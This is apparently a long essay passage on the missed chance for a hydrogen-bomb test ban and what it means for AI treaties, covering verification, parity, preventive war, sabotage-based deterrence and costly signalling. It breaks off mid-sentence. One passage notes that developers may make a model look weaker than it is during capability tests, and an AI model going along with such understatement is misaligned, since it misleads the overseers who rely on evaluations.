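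Even in the worst case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within a few months of each other. York considered such a gap meaningless given the time needed to build an arsenal. The United States also tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb in November 1952, which was probably more powerful than the device the Soviets tested the following August. York concluded that, contrary to common belief, restraint would almost surely not have led to disaster.

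In terms of the expected-value argument for negotiating, York estimated the downside of trying and found it small. At best, he thought, restraint would have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might have agreed to control it. He put the chance of this at much less than even, but thought the benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

York knew things that officials could not have known in January 1950, such as that the Soviet Union would need until 1955 and that computers would improve so quickly. His most probable alternative also assumes that Soviet scientists learned from Mike, either from its radioactive debris or from the news that a much bigger bomb was possible. Historians disagree about the debris, but Soviet equipment seems not to have been good enough to analyse it. If so, the Soviet programme depended less on the American one than York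 supposed, and the worst plausible timetable becomes more likely. His conclusion about safety still holds, because he reached it for the worst case as well.

Bundy found the technical argument persuasive but not the political one. A president who unilaterally renounced the superbomb would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. A mutual ban would have given the president some protection, because the Soviet Union would have had to break an agreement to get ahead.

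### A question that neither government asked

Bundy believed that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". He had in mind an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to carry out any thermonuclear explosion large enough for the other to detect in the atmosphere. Both could have continued theoretical research. This proposal closes the gap in Fermi and Rabi's statement, since it would have banned only what the other side could observe. The Americans had already shown that such observation was possible when they detected the first Soviet atomic test within weeks, from outside the Soviet Union.

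Bundy's most important point is that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the weapon. American officials debated what the Soviet Union would do, and Truman based his decision on its capabilities, but nobody found out by making an offer, as the United States had in 1946 with a proposal that Stalin refused.

Bundy's main complaint was that nobody explored the idea of a test ban. He did not say that Stalin would have accepted one or that it would have kept hydrogen bombs out of the world for good, and he did not think that a world without them would have been better in every way. Advocates who quote him as saying that a deal was available would be overstating his view.

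Bundy was secretary of the disarmament panel in 1952 and helped draft its final report. He therefore knew the proposal unusually well, and perhaps also had a reason to view it favorably.

The Soviet evidence is discouraging. According to York, both countries began high-priority work on hydrogen bombs in late 1949 or early 1950, after studying the subject seriously for some years. Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, David Holloway dates the Soviet test of an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb to August 1953 and that of a true superbomb to November 1955. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors did not stop the programme when they had the chance, although by then the Americans had already tested Mike.

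A standstill would nevertheless have been easier for Stalin to accept than the Baruch Plan. It required no inspectors, so the transparency–security trade-off hardly arose. The United States was ahead in 1952, so a ban on tests would have held back the Americans first. But the ban would also have left them with far more atomic bombs, and Stalin had shown no interest in staying behind. These facts could support a case that he would have accepted or that he would have refused, but neither case can be very convincing without a Soviet reply to a real offer.

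Galison and Bernstein are more helpful on the American side. They reject the usual story of two fixed camps, one led by Teller and the other by Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the superbomb during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging it again, and until September 1949 Oppenheimer and Conant, despite some doubts, endorsed the AEC's efforts to develop it. Scientists who changed their minds this often might have accepted a compromise such as a mutual test ban, but they were unlikely to lobby for one steadily. Galison and Bernstein call York's alternative timetables interesting but choose not to pursue them, so their article neither confirms nor refutes his estimate of the risk.

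Holloway describes how the hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 to 1954 shook political leaders. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. At the Geneva summit of 1955, Eisenhower tried to make Soviet leaders understand that a country using such weapons risked destroying itself. By the mid-1950s, leaders on both sides understood that nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others understood it too. This shared understanding would have greatly helped anyone proposing a test standstill, but it came largely from the tests that a standstill would have prevented.

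### The hydrogen bomb in Markey's essay on AI

Senator Edward Markey mentions hydrogen bombs once in his Scientific American essay, writing that the United States "kicked off a vast cold war arms race" by developing them. At the end of the essay, he writes that the country "fired the starting gun". He does not discuss the committee's 1949 report or the 1952 proposal.

The starting gun is a poor image because Stalin's crash programme for an atomic bomb began in August 1945, and the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb programmes became priorities at about the same time. Oppenheimer's record is also more complicated than the essay implies. He supported the superbomb for much of the 1940s and, even while opposing it, recommended a larger and more varied stock of atomic bombs. In 1949 he advised the United States to hold back on its own, which is different from the cooperation with "deepest antagonists"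 that Markey admires.

Fermi, Rabi and Bush would be better examples for Markey's argument. They wanted an agreement with an enemy before the weapon existed, tied to an event the enemy could not easily hide. Markey's recommendations are mostly domestic, including bills on children's privacy, algorithmic transparency and keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons. None of them calls for the United States and a rival to both refrain from a specific next step in AI development.

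### Looking for a visible step in AI

A hydrogen bomb test was well suited to a standstill. The General Advisory Committee had written that only a test could show whether a design would work, so a country could hardly rely on the weapon without one. Other countries could detect the explosion, and it would come years before the country testing the bomb had an arsenal.

Later test bans support the claim about detection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no clear case of anyone violating a test ban. The closest is an ambiguous event in 1979, known as the Vela incident. Today a worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors sound waves, tremors and radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty that created the network would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several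 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

Even with nuclear tests, it was sometimes unclear what counted as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953 used fusion fuel but was not a superbomb, and was probably less powerful than the largest American fission bomb. The Americans had set off two smaller experiments involving fusion in 1951. If an agreement had banned "hydrogen bomb tests" without defining them, governments would soon have argued about which of these it covered. Negotiators would have needed to limit the yield or the amount of fusion.

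The most obvious AI counterpart to a bomb test is a very large training run, the computation that produces a new model. It is a necessary step and requires a great many specialised chips. But it leaves no debris in the atmosphere, and from outside a data centre it is hard to tell training a new model from running existing ones for customers.

Baker therefore considers verification inside data centres, where the chips themselves would carry mechanisms for showing whether a training run had complied with the rules. Inspectors would check that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker thinks these inspections might cost about as much as those states accept under nuclear non-proliferation agreements, or less. States would have to disclose where their data centres were, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United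 States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

This hopeful comparison is with nuclear inspections, but Bush's idea was attractive in 1952 because it needed no inspections. An AI standstill checked in Baker's way would bring back the problem of inspection, which a test ban avoided. According to Baker, success depends on inspectors being able to verify the chips without learning the owners' secrets, and in 2023 engineers still had to develop methods for doing this.

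Timing is a more serious difference. A country that detected a rival's hydrogen bomb test knew that an arsenal might follow in a few years. A completed training run produces the model itself, and its owner can start running copies at once. A rival that learned of the run only when it ended would have little time to respond. Verifying an AI standstill would therefore require detecting preparations for a run or the run in progress.

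The accumulation of chips is easier to observe than training and would give earlier warning. But chips have many uses, so a ban on new data centres would stop much ordinary business along with the dangerous work. Limiting how owners use their chips would disrupt less business, but it would again require inspectors or mechanisms on the chips.

Secret sites would be a problem with either kind of limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first verification system focused on facilities that states had declared, and according to Baker, it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments gave inspectors wider powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s. An AI agreement that counted chips only in declared data centres would have the same weakness. It would also depend on ordinary computer chips not being good enough to replace specialised ones.

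A third possibility is to stop at a measured level of capability. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model reaches a certain score on an objective test of offensive cyber skills. This kind of limit is closest to what people fear. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and Baker notes that any threshold based on it should change as better algorithms let developers do more with less. But a rival could not measure a model's abilities from abroad. It would need access to the model, or would have to trust someone who had it, and the developer would have an incentive to make the model look weaker than it was.

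No single step in AI is therefore as good a stopping point as a nuclear test. The best arrangement would probably monitor the number and use of chips for warning signs, then test a project's capability to decide whether the project had to stop. That is much more complicated than Bush's proposal and closer to the general standstill that Nitze dismissed because he thought the two sides would never agree on the definitions.

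The nuclear record does suggest that it is useful to work on detection before there is a treaty. Americans could discuss a test ban in 1949 because they could already detect a test, and states built the present sensor network without waiting for the comprehensive test ban to take effect. Baker similarly recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. A government that waited for a treaty before working on detection would be like Truman's advisers if they had received Fermi and Rabi's idea with no way of knowing that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

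## Opposite lessons from the same history

Fermi, Rabi and Bush wanted an agreement on the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one. Others have concluded from much the same history that rivals accept limits only once they are evenly matched, that a country with a temporary lead should consider force, or that the race was partly imaginary. Each conclusion contradicts a different part of the missed-opportunity argument.

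### Limits that came after parity

The missed-opportunity argument assumes that states give up the least by making an agreement before they have arsenals. Boudreaux and colleagues, in the 2025 study that Hatz summarises, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They attribute the treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other.

The reasoning is that a country safe from its rival gains little by accepting limits, and the weaker side suspects that any limits are meant to keep it weak. Once neither can escape retaliation, both can address dangers they share. In the 1960s the shared danger was that many more countries would get the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. He thought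 the cost might then fall by a factor of two to five, so that many others could afford them. The superpowers formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, began serious negotiations in 1965 and had a treaty by 1968.

But only mutual vulnerability seems to have been necessary, not parity. A country with far fewer missiles than its rival can still destroy the rival's cities. In 1963 the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles, yet it joined the United States and Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Some limits have needed neither. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, although it renounced the arrangement twelve years later.

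The claim that limits follow parity best fits agreements that restrict the superpowers' own main weapons, such as the missile agreements of the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty constrained the superpowers much less, since it mostly restricted other countries.

The advice to wait has an obvious drawback when applied to AI. Two countries that are equally able to build superintelligence are safer from each other than if only one could build it, but neither is less likely to lose control of what it builds. Parity may not make the race less intense either. In the model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, spending more on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

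The best reply to Boudreaux and colleagues is therefore that the United States and China might face a shared danger before they reach parity in AI. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks advanced AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Washington and Beijing could both want to prevent that, whichever had the better models. Boudreaux and colleagues would presumably answer that the two governments must first see the danger in the same way.

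Governments that think a treaty has to wait can still cooperate on safety. Hatz's review includes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with China, the Soviet Union and, later, Russia. Simple devices were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

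### Whether being behind makes China want a deal

Ferguson accepts the parity argument for the Soviet Union but thinks China is too exposed to an American cyberattack to wait. In the spring of 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found, among other flaws, a 27-year-old vulnerability in an operating system that many firewalls run on. Ferguson wrote in June that the United States would have such models at least six months before China did.

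He proposes that the two countries use their joint lead in AI to stop models this powerful from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. But China had no such model when he wrote, so a ban starting then would have barred China from getting one. If the ban had started only after China built its own, the two sides would have reached rough parity first, and Ferguson's exception would have disappeared.

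The Soviet refusal of 1946 is the obvious counterexample. Ferguson's paper does not mention the Baruch Plan, but his reasoning can accommodate it. Let *A* be what the weaker country gets from signing now, *B* what it can expect if it catches up first, *r* the chance that the stronger country attacks or coerces it in the meantime, and *L* the loss if that happens. It should sign now if:

A > (1 − r) × B − r × L

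Suppose *A* is 4, *B* is 10 and *L* is 20. If *r* is 0.1, waiting is worth 7 and the weaker country should wait. If *r* is 0.3, waiting is worth 1 and it should sign. The two options are worth the same when *r* is 0.2.

Stalin had good reasons to wait. The Baruch Plan offered him little, he expected to catch up, and the small American stockpile and his own large army made waiting less dangerous. The Soviet refusal therefore does not refute Ferguson, but it shows that being behind is not enough by itself to make a country accept a treaty. The exception for China thus depends on *r* being much higher than it was for Stalin, or *B* much lower.

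On *r*, Ferguson argues that today's American leaders show far less restraint than Truman did. He may be right, but China has nuclear weapons and Stalin did not. If those weapons protect China from the worst kinds of attack, they also weaken the motive Ferguson relies on.

The evidence on *B* is mixed. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Anthropic has urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese leaders who expected that policy to succeed might settle for a deal. But Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, which is a fairly short time to wait.

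The formula also leaves out a third option, striking first. Ferguson himself calls control of the Taiwan Strait China's most obvious pre-emptive move, because nearly all the best chips come from Taiwan. He thinks Beijing might manage this without an invasion or a blockade, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and daring the United States to resist. A frightened country that is behind might negotiate or might take a large risk, and Ferguson gives reasons for both. His argument is better as advice to the two governments than as a prediction of what China will do.

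China's own nuclear history doesn't settle the matter. After its first test in 1964, it was weaker than both superpowers and on bad terms with both, yet it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, even though the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power. In 1996, when its arsenal was much smaller than America's or Russia's, it signed the comprehensive test ban but has never ratified it.

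The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) agrees with Ferguson that China is behind, especially in advanced models and the hardware to run them, but makes the opposite recommendation. It concludes that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up. It expects Americans to obey the rules because their courts enforce treaties, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that its own side does not. The institute compares this with how Germany treated the Versailles settlement and how the Soviet Union treated nuclear arms control.

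Ferguson and the institute both expect China to have a reason to talk, but they disagree about whether it would comply. The Soviet record partly supports each of them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But it destroyed the missiles banned by the 1987 missile treaty, which had inspections. The institute's warning is therefore a strong argument against an AI treaty that relies on trust, but a much weaker one against a treaty that each side can check.

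### Calls for war while America had the advantage

Some people in the late 1940s agreed that the time to act was before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but they rejected the second premise of the missed-opportunity argument. They thought an agreement could not be reached, at least without a threat of war.

The best-known of them was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) examines what he recommended in more than a dozen public statements on Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. Russell never called for an immediate, unprovoked attack. In September 1945 he said that only an American war to establish a world empire could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Until 1947 he wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control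 of atomic energy or joined a world government, and he expected Moscow to give in.

His confidence did not last. In March 1948 he still supported the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins attributes the change to the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and to Moscow's continued refusal of the Baruch Plan, a plan for peaceful control whose failure had become part of the case for war.

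Russell's defenders stress that he wanted to prevent a war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, treats the threat of war as a strategy that Russell adopted for a few unusual years and dropped when circumstances changed. Russell had supported appeasing Hitler, regretted it, and did not want to repeat the mistake with Stalin. But his policy was the same in May 1948 as in 1947, and only his guess about how the Soviets would reply had changed. A policy that seems peaceful or warlike depending on such a guess needs much better evidence than Russell had, and Perkins concedes that Russell was also wrong about whether the West could easily win.

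Albert Einstein shared Russell's aim of world government and his view that some wars were justified, but he did not want to threaten war. According to Blitz, he would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, gone ahead without it and tried to win it over later. This would not have restricted the Soviet bomb programme, so it was safer than Russell's policy but might have achieved much less.

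In 1949 the Harvard Crimson's *War with Russia discussed by George Fielding Eliot* reviewed *If Russia Strikes*, in which Eliot, an American military writer, assumed that war would come and considered only when. He thought the Soviet Union had about one more year in which it could attack successfully, and the West about three. The reviewer complained that the book was mainly guesswork and "dangerously close" to warmongering. A few months later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

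Calls for war continued after the Soviet test ended the American monopoly. According to Time's *Background For War*, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in 1950 that the country should consider a "war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for offering to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Supporters of war now argued that the American advantage would never again be as large. They had made much the same argument during the monopoly, and people could keep making it as long as the Soviet arsenal was growing.

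Time concluded that a preventive war would be a tragic blunder, because even if American bombers wrecked Soviet cities, the Soviet leaders could move into the major cities of Western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb its allies' cities, invade and fight the Red Army, or leave the cities to the Communists.

Perkins mentions secret Pentagon plans from these years for surprise nuclear attacks. But a war plan is not a decision to go to war, and *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study of striking first, finds that preventive war was never seriously considered in the United States. It gives a moral aversion to starting wars as the most important reason. It also cites George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler.

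The best reply to Eliot is that the war he thought certain never came, although Kennedy later put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Even so, a war in 1949 would have caused much of the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

People who campaign for an AI treaty also believe that time is running out, and they could be just as wrong about how much is left. But their mistake would do much less harm. A government that negotiates because it thinks it has two years, when it really has ten, loses some time and perhaps some advantage, whereas a war started on the same belief cannot be undone. Believing that time is running out should therefore make people more willing to negotiate early, but it is a poor reason to use force.

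### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a different use of the threat of force, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains it, if each great power could disable the other's most important AI infrastructure, neither would try to dominate the world with superintelligence, because it would expect the attempt to fail. The strategy also includes making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

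This is much more restrained than preventive war. The threat is mutual, whereas Russell's depended on an American monopoly. It also targets a project rather than a whole country, and a government can avoid attack by stopping the project.

The newer proposal's name refers to mutual assured destruction, but its timing is closer to that of Russell's policy. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after its rival has used nuclear weapons, whereas under the newer proposal it would act before its rival had used anything, once it judged that a project had gone too far. That is hard to judge because no single step in AI development is as visible as a bomb test. The target would also have nuclear weapons and might treat sabotage as an act of war.

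Baum and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, apply deterrence in nearly the opposite way. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. Their proposal requires that infrastructure to be safe from attack, while the previous one requires it to be vulnerable. A government that tried to follow both would have to defend its own sabotage as legitimate while condemning its rival's.

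Supporters of sabotage could reply that the threat of sabotage might lead to a treaty. If two governments each expected the other to stop a dash for superintelligence, they would lose little by promising not to attempt one. The parity argument would then support early limits, because both sides would be vulnerable before either had superintelligence. But even if the threat replaced trust, a treaty would still need agreed definitions and ways to check compliance.

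### Races that only one side was running

The missed-opportunity argument also assumes that there was a race to stop, and its fourth premise makes the same assumption about AI. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) questions this assumption with two cases in which Americans rushed to beat a rival who had decided not to compete.

The first is the German atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Fear of a Nazi bomb was a major motive for the scientists who then built the American one. Their project took up 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year. But in June 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale effort. Its physicists and its armaments minister thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg also could not rule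 out that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. He and a young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

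Belfield estimates that the first mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the second brought large missile forces forward by about five years. Without the American rush, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control could have been much better. On this view, the best opportunity came before anyone proposed a treaty, and starting the race ended it. The decade estimate is speculative, though, and assumes the Soviet Union would not have built a bomb on its own much sooner.

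A commenter, Stefan, objected that two chosen cases cannot show a pattern. Belfield had mentioned contrary cases only briefly and left them out of the conclusions. Belfield accepted the point and replied that the essay was a cautionary tale, meant to make people check whether they were in a similar situation. The following table adds other cases from the essay and York's account of the hydrogen bomb.

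| Period | What one side believed about the other | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1944 | Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb | Germany gave up a full-scale effort in 1942 | Overestimate |
| 1945–1949 | The Soviet Union needed about ten years to build one | It needed four | Underestimate |
| 1949–1952 | The Soviet Union would try to build a hydrogen bomb | Both countries made it a priority at about the same time | None |
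| 1954–1957 | The Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers | It had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956, and they could not reach the United States | Overestimate |
| 1957–1961 | The Soviet Union was building hundreds of long-range missiles | It had four | Overestimate |
| 1970s | The United States would cheat on the ban on biological weapons | It had already ended its programme | Overestimate |

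Overestimates are more common here, but Belfield was looking for them, so the count proves little. The dates are more informative. Between 1945 and 1952, the years the missed-opportunity argument is about, the Soviet Union really was building the weapons, and American officials underestimated how quickly it would succeed. Belfield's warning applies to 1942 and 1957 but not to the Baruch Plan or the hydrogen bomb.

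Another commenter, Christian, thought the essay suffered from hindsight, because in 1939 a Nazi bomb was a real possibility and would have been so terrible that the scientists were right to act. Belfield agreed that starting was defensible, but pointed out that better information would have been valuable by 1942 and that both programmes continued after the truth was known.

Belfield mainly worried that fear of China would lead the United States into a similar mistake over AI, with a crash programme costing about $84 billion a year. Private spending has since far exceeded that figure. Ferguson uses an estimate that four American companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, and describes two races, one between countries and one between companies. Proof that Beijing was not racing would remove an important excuse for haste, but the American companies would still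 be competing with one another.

Treaty advocates can use much of Belfield's argument. Bohr wanted openness to solve the problem of a race that rests on a mistake, and Belfield likewise suggests watching where researchers go, how much computing power a rival uses and what its government spends. If neither side is trying to win, an agreement to disclose these things should be fairly easy to reach and might be all they need. Sarah Kreps gives another reason for such an agreement in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge each other.

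However, information is more useful before a crash programme begins. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb, and according to Belfield, he was the only scientist who resigned. The United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

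## How to tell whether a rival would make a deal

Belfield's cases show how damaging it can be to misjudge whether a rival is racing. A government considering a treaty must also judge whether the rival would accept one, which is harder. It cannot simply ask, because a rival with no intention of agreeing may still want to sound willing, either to win support abroad or to keep the other side talking while it catches up.

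Governments can also be too suspicious. Larson (2000), in *Anatomy of Mistrust*, examines five periods in which the United States and the Soviet Union might have settled some of their differences. Larson concludes that the two governments' goals were often compatible, but that American leaders often refused Soviet offers to negotiate because they feared a trap. This supports the idea that rivals can miss a deal both would have liked. But the earliest of the five periods begins with Stalin's death in 1953, so the book does not show that Washington missed a deal with Stalin.

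### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying up front, for instance to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment so public that people at home will punish them for breaking it.

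A gesture reassures a rival only if it is harder for a dishonest government to make than for an honest one. If a peace conference costs both kinds of government the same amount, and both can afford it, holding one gives a rival very little evidence of honesty. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A state that plans to keep a treaty has less to fear from inspectors than one that plans to break it, so it should be more willing to let them in.

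In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes test Kydd's model in the laboratory and report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The experiment is a useful check on the model's logic, but its participants had much less to lose than a government deciding whether to reveal its weapons plants.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time, like the yearly expense of maintaining a commitment. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender recovers some of their value by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more believable when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when it was low. This is encouraging for arms control because the cost of equipment for checking a treaty is roughly reducible. A government that buys the equipment early wastes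 the money unless there is a treaty to check.

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a way of using such signals, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step on its own and invites the other to respond. If the other side does something comparable, the first takes a bigger step, and so on. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, announced a halt to American atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and that year's test ban treaty soon followed.

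It is difficult to make a step both safe and convincing, because a bluffer can also take a step that is easy to undo. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) therefore advises governments that want a rival to reciprocate to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Osgood, who was more concerned with protecting the country that goes first, gave nearly the opposite advice. To make up for weak signals, he recommended sending them for a considerable time, even without a response. That makes sense if a bluffer would find it hard to keep going that long, but it also gives a hostile rival more time to take advantage.

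### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is open, meaning that it would accept and keep some agreement the government could also live with. Otherwise the rival is closed. Let *p* be this starting chance, *a* the share of open rivals that would send a particular signal, and *b* the share of closed rivals that would send it. After seeing the signal, the government should put the chance that its rival is open at:

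(p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 20 per cent chance of being open to a deal. If 60 per cent of open rivals and 40 per cent of closed ones would give a speech in favour of a treaty, a speech raises that chance to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27 per cent. If the rival instead does something difficult, which 40 per cent of open rivals but only 5 per cent of closed ones would do, the chance rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or about 67 per cent.

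A rival that is open to a deal is less likely to do the difficult thing than to give the speech. But doing the difficult thing is much better evidence of openness, because open rivals are eight times as likely as closed ones to do it and only 1.5 times as likely to give the speech.

The speech still raises the estimate a little. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, likewise finds in a model of crisis bargaining that cheap talk can affect what states believe about each other's intentions. More speeches add very little to the first, because a government that has decided to sound peaceful will give all of them. If each were independent evidence, five would raise the chance to about 65 per cent, nearly as much as the difficult act.

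If the rival does not do the difficult thing, the chance that it would make a deal falls only to about 14 per cent, because most rivals open to a deal wouldn't have done it either.

### Gorbachev's pause in testing

The hardest number to estimate is *b*, the chance that a closed rival would send the same signal. On 6 August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev began a pause in Soviet nuclear tests that lasted about 19 months. The United States thought *b* was high and kept testing, carrying out more than 20 tests in that time.

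President Reagan saw the Soviet Union's long pause in nuclear testing mostly as propaganda, as Bidgood and Revill describe, even though a pause that the other side ignores looks like a costly signal. He told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". The United States was modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet Union's own modernisation had slowed. American officials also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a pause in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later.

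In the example's terms, Reagan thought a closed Soviet Union would have paused too. If 40 per cent of open rivals and 30 per cent of closed ones would pause, a pause raises the chance that a rival is open from 20 per cent to only 25 per cent.

Gorbachev's handling of the announcement made things worse. He wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and went public the next day, which Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Washington hurriedly invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and the Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing such steps privately before announcing them.

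Reagan's suspicion had some basis. Soviet papers prepared for the 1986 summit at Reykjavik noted that limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons. But a government can want both an advantage and an agreement, and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. The pause did not produce a joint halt, but Bidgood and Revill think it helped revive talks about test limits. The two countries carried out a joint verification experiment in 1988 and ratified two older testing treaties in 1990.

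### Signals worth looking for

A government can prepare for this problem by deciding which acts by a rival would change its mind and working out how a bluffer might fake them without giving up much.

| Signal | What it costs a state that is bluffing | How a bluffer could make it cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting inspectors | They may find secret work, or force the state to stop or move it | Agree in principle, then never settle when and where they can go |
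| Disclosing sites | The rival learns where to look, and the state cannot take the information back | Disclose only what the rival already knows |
| Pausing a visible activity | The state falls behind in something it still needs to do | Pause just after finishing |
| Negotiating over staging | The state has to say what it would give up and when, so it loses an excuse for refusing | Drag out the talks to gain time |
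| Giving officials authority to bargain | They may agree to something the leader never meant to accept | Disown them afterwards |
| Paying a price at home | The leader angers generals, industries or voters and gets nothing for it | Choose opponents who have no power |

Accepting inspectors and disclosing sites would be the most convincing signals, but even a state open to a deal may refuse to do either because of the transparency–security trade-off. Henry Wallace had a similar objection to the staging of the Baruch Plan. The signals lower in the table are weaker but safer to send, so a cautious state that wants an agreement will probably begin with them.

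### What Moscow signalled in 1945 and 1946

Stalin's agreement in December 1945 to create a UN commission on atomic energy was weak evidence that he would make a deal, because it committed him to almost nothing. The commission could only make proposals, and he kept his veto on security matters. A year later, his deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, cited the resolution that created the commission to argue that the Security Council should direct any future inspection bodies, according to a secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

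Gromyko's proposal of June 1946 is no better as evidence. It asked the United States to disarm before any inspections, so a Soviet Union closed to a deal had at least as much reason to propose it as one open to a deal. The Soviet press doesn't seem to have been preparing readers for a compromise either. On 21 June it printed most of Gromyko's speech and reported that six governments had approved Baruch's proposals, but it had not yet told readers what those proposals were, according to *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946).

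The Soviet statements on inspection that autumn are more interesting, because historians can compare them with what Stalin was writing in private. He was on holiday at Sochi while his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was in New York for the United Nations, so they used coded cables to settle much that they would normally have discussed in person.

Skobel'tsyn, the physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had complained in a letter on 12 October that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. He sent the letter to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, according to Holloway's commentary for the Wilson Center. The letter did not immediately affect Molotov's drafting. The four points on disarmament that Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98*, sent Stalin for approval on 27 October did not mention inspection. But the next day Stalin told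 an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov gave his speech a day later, and *Time* called it "far sharper" than Stalin's answers.

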